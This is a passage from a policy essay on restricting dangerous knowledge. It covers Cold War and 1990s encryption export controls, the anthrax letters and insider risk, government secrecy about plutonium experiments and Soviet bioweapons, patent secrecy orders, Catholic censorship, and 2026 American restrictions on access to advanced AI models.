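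Malcolm Williamson devised a simpler scheme that autumn, which lets two strangers agree on a key in public. For example, they might openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 4, calculates 3⁴, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 13. The other secretly picks 6 and sends 15, the remainder from 3⁶. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by 17 again. Both get a remainder of 16, which they can use as a key although neither has sent it.

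Academics who knew nothing of this work soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed public-key cryptography in a January 1976 paper, and that November they published a key exchange like Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the method now called RSA. Ellis calls Cocks's method a special case of RSA.

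| Idea | Secret version | Public version | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, January 1976 | 6 years |
| Method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Public key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |

These leads may be slightly too long, because van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* dates the start of Diffie and Hellman's discoveries to 1975. The average lead is 3.8 years, which corresponds to a yearly rediscovery rate of about 0.26 in the model of how long a secret lasts. This is close to the illustrative rate of 0.2.

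But three cases are a very small sample, and they are not independent, because the MIT group was looking for a way to carry out Diffie and Hellman's proposal. The sample also leaves out any secrets that nobody has rediscovered. Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers, took much longer to rediscover. GCHQ's American counterpart, the NSA, and designers at IBM knew of it in the mid-1970s, but academics published it only around 1990.

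GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention. Because the method had been public for about twenty years before the disclosure, GCHQ's secrecy in that period hid little more than who had invented it first.

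GCHQ also made little use of its lead. Cocks recalls that it looked into using the methods in practice, but the technology of the 1970s was inadequate. His colleagues worried about authentication, since a recipient could not be sure who had sent a number. Ellis learned of a solution from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Open discussion also exposed flawed methods. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a different public-key method in 1978, and Shamir showed how to break it in 1982.

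### Pressure on American researchers

American law treated encryption as a weapon. Anyone who wanted to export an item on the State Department's Munitions List needed a licence that named the product and the customer. Until 1983 the list covered every cryptographic product. It also covered "technical data", which could include a researcher's account of a method.

The Commerce Department controlled exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, and by law it had to consider whether foreigners could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department controlled exports of munitions and could ignore that question, as the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) explains. Officials could therefore refuse an export licence for encryption, which was treated as a munition, without asking whether the refusal would keep the product from anyone.

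When academics began to make important discoveries in cryptography, the NSA tried to slow them down. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts that an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a talk by Hellman's group might break the export laws. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptography research from the National Science Foundation, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should fund the research.

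*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) reports that the US government wanted the kind of control over cryptography that it claimed over nuclear energy under the "born secret" doctrine. The NSA hoped that a study group set up by the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication. The group instead proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. The arrangement began in 1980 as a two-year experiment and was still going in 1996. The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the National Research Council found no sign of lasting harm to academic research.

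This mild arrangement imposed little burden, but it probably did not protect much, because authors could decline to take part or ignore the advice, and researchers abroad had no reason to submit anything.

### Limits on key length

The government had more success controlling products. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and a leading software firm, RSA Data Security, agreed on faster approval for exports that used certain methods with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The rules also limited the public keys in these products to 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer to give the same protection, because attackers can factor them instead of trying every possibility.

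The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit export limit and suspected it was a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A few months later an MIT student did it in the same time with one $83,000 machine. That machine would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

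Even such weak encryption could hinder an intelligence agency that intercepts messages in bulk. Diffie and Landau point out that its equipment has a fraction of a second to determine whether a message is worth recording. An agency can spend a few days breaking one message it knows is interesting, but it can't do the same for a million encrypted messages to find out which one is interesting.

Banks could get strong encryption because officials accepted that the financial system needed it. Other businesses had more trouble. In one case reported to the National Research Council, intruders copied computer files from a multinational company's support office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made this difficult because a Chinese company owned the site.

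The limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, where people could legally use any kind. American software firms made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a version of its web browser with strong encryption in shops but offered a weak one for download, since foreigners could use the download too. Most Americans downloaded the weak one. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this effect at home at least as much as the effect abroad.

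### The Clipper chip and PGP

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the general market. Officials feared that such devices would make wiretaps useless, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative called the Clipper chip. The chip used a secret NSA encryption method with an 80-bit key, much stronger than the 40-bit products. But two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen to the calls.

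The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, even though almost every written comment it received opposed the plan. Few people bought the chips. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the strong encryption while disabling the government's access.

Clipper would have relied heavily on trustworthy insiders, because anyone who obtained both sets of key parts could have listened to every user. Since it was voluntary, it also had little chance of catching careful criminals, who could buy a different encryption product.

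They could also get strong encryption free. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for over a year, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a book. The typeface made the code easy to scan back into a computer file. The government did not object. It maintained that source code needed a licence in electronic form but not on paper, so an exporter could legally post the book abroad to be scanned.

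### What the courts decided

People often cite two lawsuits as having struck down the export controls. Neither produced a lasting ruling that did so.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the US government in February 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* describes what followed. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and in December she found the State Department's rules an unconstitutional prior restraint. But the government had just moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department, whose new rules were largely the same. In August 1997 Patel found these unconstitutional too, and ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or others who used or published his program.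 Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed.

In May 1999 three appeal judges upheld Patel's decision by two to one. This is the ruling people usually quote, but it lasted less than five months. In September the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel.

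Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. A government lawyer told Patel that officials would not enforce several parts of them and did not want researchers to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. In 2003 Patel ruled for the government because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement, without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. The law professor Michael Froomkin complained in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) that the government had repeatedly softened rules just as courts seemed ready to strike them down.

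Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, a holding that still stands. The judges added that national security can outweigh this protection, and they did not strike down the regulations. They told the lower court to consider whether Junger could challenge the amended version.

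Patel's early rulings are also weak precedent, because they concerned regulations that the government has since replaced, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. As with *The Progressive*, the government avoided a final ruling from a higher court. In practice, a researcher could publish encryption software in 2003, but had to rely partly on official promises.

### How the controls ended

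In 1996 a National Research Council committee, most of whose members held security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would on balance do more good than harm. The government made no immediate concession, but over the next four years it gave way in steps:

- In late 1996 it moved most encryption to the Commerce Department. For the next two years, firms could export 56-bit products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys.
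- In September 1998 it eased exports of 56-bit products without that promise. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had broken a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine.
- In January 2000 it stopped using key length as a main test. Firms could export mass-market products of any strength after a single review, and programmers could post freely available source code if they notified the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence.
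- In July 2000 it dropped licences for exports to the European Union and several other countries.

Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a large demand for encryption and made software harder to control. Programmers around the world were also writing open-source software together, so there was often no manufacturer to license. Congress was close to forcing the change with a bill. The government also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if firms could afford to build strong encryption into it.

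### Whether the controls worked

Critics of the export controls could point to many other sources of encryption. By March 1996, Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 cryptographic products worldwide, including American ones. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* called the controls futile and named strong methods developed abroad. The National Research Council accepted that major powers used their own encryption, which was unbreakable in practice, and that American export rules could not stop them.

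But a long list of products exaggerates what outsiders could easily use. The National Research Council read brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British product accepted a single-character key, and an Israeli one came with a master password from the vendor. So some skill was still needed, although American products were not clearly better. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA also found no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption, the kind most people would use.

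Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected encryption to spread eventually and wanted to delay it, a more modest aim than the one critics usually tested the controls against. The council's committee judged that the controls had significantly delayed its spread, because American firms made over half the world's sales of information technology. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, wrote that it "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years.

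The controls may only partly explain why so few people used encryption. For most of those forty years, few private buyers wanted it. The National Research Council noted that few people used it even in the United States, where it was legal, which suggests that lack of interest was partly responsible. But the American comparison is imperfect, because the export rules had weakened the products sold there too.

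The evidence for delay is strongest for web browsers in the 1990s. Netscape introduced encrypted web connections in 1994, but until about 2000 most foreign users of American browsers got weak encryption, even though a strong version already existed. Ordinary users therefore waited up to six years for the strong version, while foreign governments and anyone willing to install PGP faced almost no delay.

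Delaying ordinary users' adoption of encryption could still help an intelligence agency. *It Came From Planet Clipper* observes that an encrypted message once stood out, but no longer does among so much other encrypted data. Suppose that one message in 10,000 comes from a target, and that targets encrypt half of theirs. If other people encrypt 1% of their messages, about one encrypted message in 200 comes from a target. If they also encrypt half, the figure falls to one in 10,000, no better than choosing messages at random.

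The controls did not keep strong encryption from determined users, but they probably kept it out of mass products for several years. Most of the people left with weak protection were not surveillance targets. The agencies that benefited have published little about what they learned, so it is unknown whether the controls prevented much serious harm.

### Weak keys that outlasted the rules

Some of the harm came to light only in 2015, when researchers announced two attacks on web encryption called FREAK and Logjam. In the 1990s, software makers had built the weak export-grade keys into their products so that exported browsers could communicate with American websites. Many never removed them after the rules changed. An attacker able to alter traffic between a browser and a website could trick both into using a 512-bit key, which by then was cheap to break. FREAK targeted RSA, and Logjam targeted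 the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published.

Many websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site. Software makers released fixes, and there is no public evidence that criminals made much use of either attack. Still, both Americans and foreigners had been exposed for fifteen years after the restriction lost its purpose. Officials could hardly have foreseen this risk when they agreed to the limits in 1992.

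### Why encryption was so hard to control

The National Research Council thought governments could control encryption hardware much like ordinary munitions. Software was different, because copying it costs almost nothing and every copy is perfect. A customs officer could not tell a disk of encryption software from any other disk, and one copy abroad could supply everyone there. AI model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, are similarly easy to copy, though Vermeer urges caution about basing AI governance on the governance of encryption.

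Encryption software also runs on ordinary computers, so inspectors had no scarce material or machine to count. Governments could not restrict computers without stopping most of modern business. Businesses also had lawful uses for encryption, and their demand gave the firms selling it a strong reason to look for ways round the rules. An American company could legally sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell it. In 1996 RSA Data Security announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

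Only an agreement among supplier countries could have cut off foreign sources of encryption. The United States obtained one in December 1998, when the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each member decided how to apply the rule. European governments were learning about ECHELON, a network that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to intercept commercial communications. Many Europeans suspected that it served American business, and their governments became more interested in protecting their own messages than in helping the United States read them. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners, including the United States.

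## Misuse from inside, and what secrecy costs

The Europeans who distrusted ECHELON were worried about the people who ran it. A restriction can keep every outsider ignorant and still fail if an approved scientist, or the government itself, does the harm. It can also prevent some misuse but do more harm than it prevents. The argument for restriction therefore needs its last two premises, that insiders are trustworthy and that the drawbacks are acceptable.

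### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. At least 22 people fell ill and five died, two of them postal workers in Washington. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution. The Washington sorting office stayed closed for 26 months, and one in New Jersey for more than three years.

According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist with a security clearance at the US Army's main biological defence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The spores were of the Ames strain, and genetic tests led investigators to a flask of Ames spores that Ivins had made and looked after. After years of sifting through more than 1,000 possible suspects, they could focus on the few people who had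 ever had access to the flask, and they ruled out everyone but Ivins. He had worked suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, and they believed he feared that his life's work on anthrax vaccines was about to fail. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury tested the evidence.

The FBI had asked outside scientists to check its methods, and their findings appeared a year after the case closed, in the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). They agreed that the spores were Ames and had not been genetically engineered, but they thought the link to the flask was weaker than prosecutors had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it. Similar mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the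 FBI had not rigorously explored. The scientists concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from, and they took no view on anyone's guilt.

Congress's auditors also reported in GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results and that its research had not fully established how the mutations arise. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, the FBI replied that science was not its only basis for naming Ivins. Ivins's lawyer said he wished there had been a trial.

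The evidence that the spores came from a laboratory is stronger than the evidence against Ivins. Scientists isolated the Ames strain from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it, so the sender almost certainly had access to laboratory stock or got it from someone who did. The sender need not have been American, because the army had shared the strain with laboratories around the world. The FBI also found inconsistent traces of Ames DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly worked on anthrax, and the National Research Council wanted a fuller review of those results.

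Fort Detrick's vetting also failed, whether or not Ivins was guilty. A federal judge ordered a panel of experts to examine his psychiatric records. Good Morning America quoted the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, as saying that Ivins had a long history of mental illness before he joined the laboratory in 1980, and that this history would have barred him from a Secret clearance if officials had known about it. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he left his mental illness off his medical forms, and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour. He kept his access to dangerous pathogens for decades.

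Restricted access did help the investigation. Steven Hatfill, another former Fort Detrick researcher, spent years under public suspicion before the FBI cleared him because he had never been able to enter the rooms where the flask was kept. But access records can clear or implicate someone only if investigators have identified the right flask, and in this case they took about six years to identify one.

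### Misuse by governments

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to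 Britain in 1989.

The secrecy succeeded by the usual standards. Thousands of insiders kept the secret for well over a decade, and no outsider is known to have stolen a weapon. But it also protected a programme that broke a treaty, and it left doctors in Sverdlovsk treating patients without knowing what had made them ill.

American officials also used secrecy to hide harm. From 1945 to 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of it so that they could set safety limits for people who handled it. *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, describes the patients as terminally ill, but several lived for decades. Most never learned what the doctors had given them.

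During the war there was a real reason for secrecy, because the existence of plutonium was itself a secret. But in April 1947 a Commission official told staff to classify documents about experiments on people if releasing them "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The patients' names became public only in 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome published them in the *Albuquerque Tribune*. A presidential committee then investigated government radiation experiments from 1944 to 1974 and found thousands. Most used small amounts of radioactive material that probably did no harm, but the committee found that officials had kept some records secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits rather than to protect the country. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for twelve people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

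Roebke adds that the Commission played down the harm that radiation and nuclear waste did to Pacific Islanders and to Native Americans in the Southwest. In each case the officials who decided what to classify worked for the body that would have had to answer for the harm. Classification law gave them no reason to refuse to classify the information, because it let them classify almost anything about plutonium.

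### Fewer possible culprits and less misuse

Restricting access to dangerous knowledge does not always reduce misuse. To take invented numbers, suppose that without restrictions outsiders would carry out 0.05 attacks a year and insiders 0.02, for a total of 0.07. A restriction that prevents four-fifths of the outsiders' attacks lowers the total to 0.03. But if the government also triples the number of insiders, to work on defences, and they are no more trustworthy than before, insiders carry out 0.06 attacks a year and the total returns to 0.07. Something like this may have happened after 2001, when Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens and also paid for many new laboratories to study them.

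An insider also tends to be more dangerous than an outsider. Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to produce a lethal anthrax weapon and failed. If the FBI is right, Ivins already had the strain, the equipment and decades of practice. One approved person with a motive may therefore be more dangerous than many hostile outsiders.

A defender of restriction can answer that insiders are at least few enough to watch. Roebke describes a secret meeting in 1951 where members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy discussed how to guard the vault that held their secrets. The staff director wanted two guards on duty, because one dishonest policeman could arrange an inside job. If one guard in a hundred would take a bribe, and guards are chosen independently, two corrupt guards would be on duty together only once in 10,000 shifts. Many laboratories use a similar rule for their most dangerous materials.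 The rule gives much less protection against a government that employs both guards and may give them the same orders.

### How patent secrecy orders work

The harm done by secrecy is easiest to measure in patent law, because patent offices keep good records. A patent normally gives an inventor exclusive rights in exchange for publishing how the invention works. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government block both the rights and the publication by issuing a secrecy order. Congress had allowed these orders during the two world wars. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that Congress made this power permanent shortly before a peace treaty with Japan would have ended the existing orders and exposed the inventions they covered.

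Patent Office staff compare each new application with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency. The current list is secret. The 1971 version, since released, included chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable rafts. If the head of an agency considers publication "detrimental to national security", the Patent Office must issue an order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not describe the invention to anyone without permission. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent, be fined or go to prison.

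The orders vary in severity. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the inventor use the technology in ordinary business. Another requires the inventor to treat the application like any classified document. A third covers cases where neither of these fits.

Each order lasts a year, but the government can renew it as often as it likes. An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift the order. According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the office passes such requests to the defence agency for a decision and expects only about five a year. Nestor points out that inventors may not know why the government chose their application, which makes it hard to argue against the order.

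The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes the Patent Office's figures:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

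Over the five years in the table, the government lifted about 0.3% of its orders each year. At that rate, an average order would last nearly four centuries. Orders will not last that long, since the government can lift many at once, as it did with almost all its wartime orders in 1945. But yearly renewal clearly does little to end orders that nobody needs any more.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who expected secrecy, and an average of only about 15 a year apply to private inventors. Those inventors can ask for compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called that right "more illusory than real" in 1980. In 2014, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over an order, and they settled for $63,000 the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

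Secrecy orders can also come too late, after foreign engineers have read a published article about the invention. American law lets inventors publish first and apply for a patent within a year, and Nestor argues that a 2013 reform widened this exception, especially for publications abroad.

### What the wartime orders did to invention

The economist Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders of the Second World War in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, a 2019 working paper. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of them, most heavily in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended, so Gross could follow what happened afterwards to the inventions and the firms that made them.

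He compared firms' patenting in the technology classes where they received secrecy orders with their patenting elsewhere, before and after the orders. Firms moved away from the affected classes, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder to bring the inventions to market. Other inventors built on them less, and later, than they otherwise would have.

Gross also concluded that the orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. The slower follow-on work is some evidence of this, because an order could hardly have held back other inventors who already knew what it covered. But that delay was also one of the harms of secrecy. The orders were meant to hinder Germany and Japan, and Gross could not measure how much they did.

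The estimates are less certain because officials selected technologies with military uses rather than choosing inventions at random, and firms might have turned to consumer products after 1945 anyway. But in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues found a similar pattern under the 1951 Act. They matched inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that were free of them, and found that much less later work built on the secret ones, even after the government lifted the orders. Because the two studies cover different periods and use different comparisons, their agreement makes it fairly likely that secrecy orders reduce later invention.

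### Catholic censorship and Italian scholarship

Catholic censorship lasted much longer and gives some idea of what happens when people adapt. In the sixteenth century the Church began to issue lists of forbidden books, which included works by Galileo and other leading scholars. The economists Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix estimated the effect in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), using data on members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They measured each scholar's quality by number of publications.

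When censorship began, the authors the Church censored were better on average than those it left alone. The gap then narrowed, and the Church censored a smaller share of authors. Blasutto and de la Croix explain this with a model in which scholars choose between subjects the Church might forbid and safer ones, and learn from whatever books they can still get. As forbidden books become scarce, talented people have less to learn from in those subjects and more reason to choose others. Another possible explanation is that the censors became more tolerant.

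Censorship reduced average output per Italian scholar by an estimated 30%, measured on a logarithmic scale, so this does not mean 30% fewer books. About half the loss came from the missing books and half from scholars moving into permitted subjects. A count of banned books would miss the second half, and a count of patent secrecy orders would miss similar losses, because nobody records the research that people decide not to begin.

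The 30% depends on the model, since nobody can observe an Italy without censorship. Italy also suffered plague, war and the loss of trade to northern Europe in these centuries, and separating the effects of these causes requires further assumptions. The Church was suppressing heresy rather than instructions for weapons, and a modern authority that restricted a narrow technical subject would probably do much less damage. The estimate is more relevant to a broad restriction that lasts for generations, or to one whose limits are so vague that careful people avoid the whole field.

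### Secrecy and public judgement of nuclear policy

Secrecy also has expenses and harms that don't appear in records of patents or books. According to Roebke, the US government spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification. Early in the Cold War, the FBI investigated the character and loyalty of more than 140,000 people in under two years. Some physicists lost their jobs because of their politics, and the head of personnel at Oak Ridge lost his for "homosexual activity".

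Wellerstein's main complaint is that secrecy weakened democratic control of nuclear weapons. He told D'Agostino that most Americans never knew how large the stockpile had become. It peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. In his view secrecy had lasting bad effects on the number of weapons, the types deployed and the strategies for using them, because a very small group made decisions that affected hundreds of millions of people. In 1951 the secretary of defence, George Marshall, even refused to tell the elected members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy how many bombs the country had, although the committee had a legal right to know.

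Wellerstein also thinks secrecy discourages people from looking for information that is already public. People joke that talking about nuclear weapons will put them on a government watch list, and even scholars assume that they can't know enough to discuss whether a president should have sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Officials who leak selectively then have more influence, because few readers can tell what they left out.

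It is hard to show that an informed public would have chosen a smaller stockpile, since many voters in the 1950s and 1960s feared the Soviet Union and might have wanted more bombs. One test came in the 1990s, when Hazel O'Leary, the secretary of energy, released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the country's plutonium and enriched uranium stocks. Steven Aftergood, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, calls this the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report, but agrees with Wellerstein that its lasting effect was limited. O'Leary's successors, like her predecessors, were less open, and Aftergood thinks facts of this kind now have less influence on politics than ever.

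Disclosure can matter more when it concerns a particular decision. In April 1991 *The New York Times* revealed Timberwind, a secret Pentagon project to build a nuclear-powered rocket. The government soon declassified the project and then ended it. It might have ended anyway, since the Cold War was over, but the disclosure let people outside the Pentagon ask whether the rocket was worth building.

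### The case for openness

When secrecy hides insiders' misuse of knowledge, one remedy is to let everyone watch everyone else. The science-fiction writer David Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, argues that markets, science and democracy all work better the more their participants know. He says privacy and secrecy laws do not protect ordinary people from the powerful, because the powerful write the laws and the exceptions. He asks for a single historical case of elites letting themselves be blinded, and prefers to give citizens the means to watch them in return.

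Brin compares society to a restaurant. Diners at open tables could easily eavesdrop, but they seldom do because others would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, a snoop could listen unseen. Brin thinks the risk of being noticed also restrains officials and companies, especially when rival groups have reason to expose each other. Regulators watch businesses, for example, and campaigning organisations watch both. In an essay on AI, Brin (2026) calls this kind of competition the only method that ever "tamed human predators".

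The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. A policeman who learns a citizen's secrets can do much more with them than the citizen can with the policeman's. Brin replies that secrecy also favors the powerful, who gain even more when only they can see. That is a fair answer to proposals for secrecy controlled from above, but it does not show that exposure restrains both sides equally. Brin also overstates his evidence when he writes that judges throw out arrests of people who film the police "every time".

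Brin's argument is much stronger for knowledge of what people do than for knowledge of how to do it. The plutonium patients needed to know that doctors had injected them, and the people of Sverdlovsk needed to know that anthrax had escaped. Neither group needed instructions for making a weapon. A government that published its experiments and accidents but kept its weapon designs secret would be doing much of what he argues for.

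Publishing the methods themselves is harder to justify when attack is easier than defence. Mutual scrutiny works if people can identify a wrongdoer in time and the wrongdoer fears punishment. Investigators took seven years to name a culprit in the anthrax case, and Aum Shinrikyo's leaders expected the world to end, so punishment was unlikely to deter them.

Suppose ten groups attempt an attack each year and defenders stop half, so five succeed. Publishing the method doubles the number of groups to twenty. If defenders learn enough from it to stop 80%, only four attacks succeed and publication has reduced harm. If they can stop only 60%, eight succeed. In general, if publication multiplies attempts by k, it reduces harm only if the share that succeed falls below 1/k of what it was. Victorian lockmakers could improve a lock once Hobbs had picked it, and few burglars copied him, so k was close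 to 1. For a pathogen with no treatment, publication may hardly change the share that succeed.

Even inspecting what people do in a laboratory can expose their methods, because inspectors see how they work as well as what they make. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials doubted that inspectors would catch a determined cheat, and feared that visits would reveal commercial secrets and the country's defences against biological attack.

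## Restricting access to advanced AI

Advanced AI might give a group like Aum Shinrikyo some of the skill it lacked. But AI is also an ordinary commercial product with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with work or study. Until 2026 the US government mainly restricted the chips that companies use to make AI models. In June of that year it began to restrict the models themselves.

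There are four different things to withhold:

- Weights: the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds. A developer can keep the file on its own guarded servers. If it publishes the file, anyone can download the model, which people then call open-weight.
- Training methods: the algorithms and practical knowledge that go into making a model. Companies keep many of these as trade secrets, and some writers want the state to classify them.
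- Chips: training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors. Since October 2022 the United States has tightly restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China.
- Access to a running model: most customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. The developer can refuse an account, block certain requests or switch the model off.

A developer cannot recall a model file once it is published, although it can restore a blocked account or cancel a stolen password. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

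A model's weights are easy to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over six hours. Running the model is harder than running an encryption program, because just holding the weights in fast memory takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is too much for a home computer, but a company could buy the chips and a small group could rent them.

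### The American controls of 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it for defence under a scheme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access by June, according to Fortune (2026).

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capability to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security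 pointed out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority, and the order cited none.

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that the classifiers sent some requests about cyber attacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, along with some attempts at distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers.

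On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the government had never before enforced export controls against access to a running model. Until then, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

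On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

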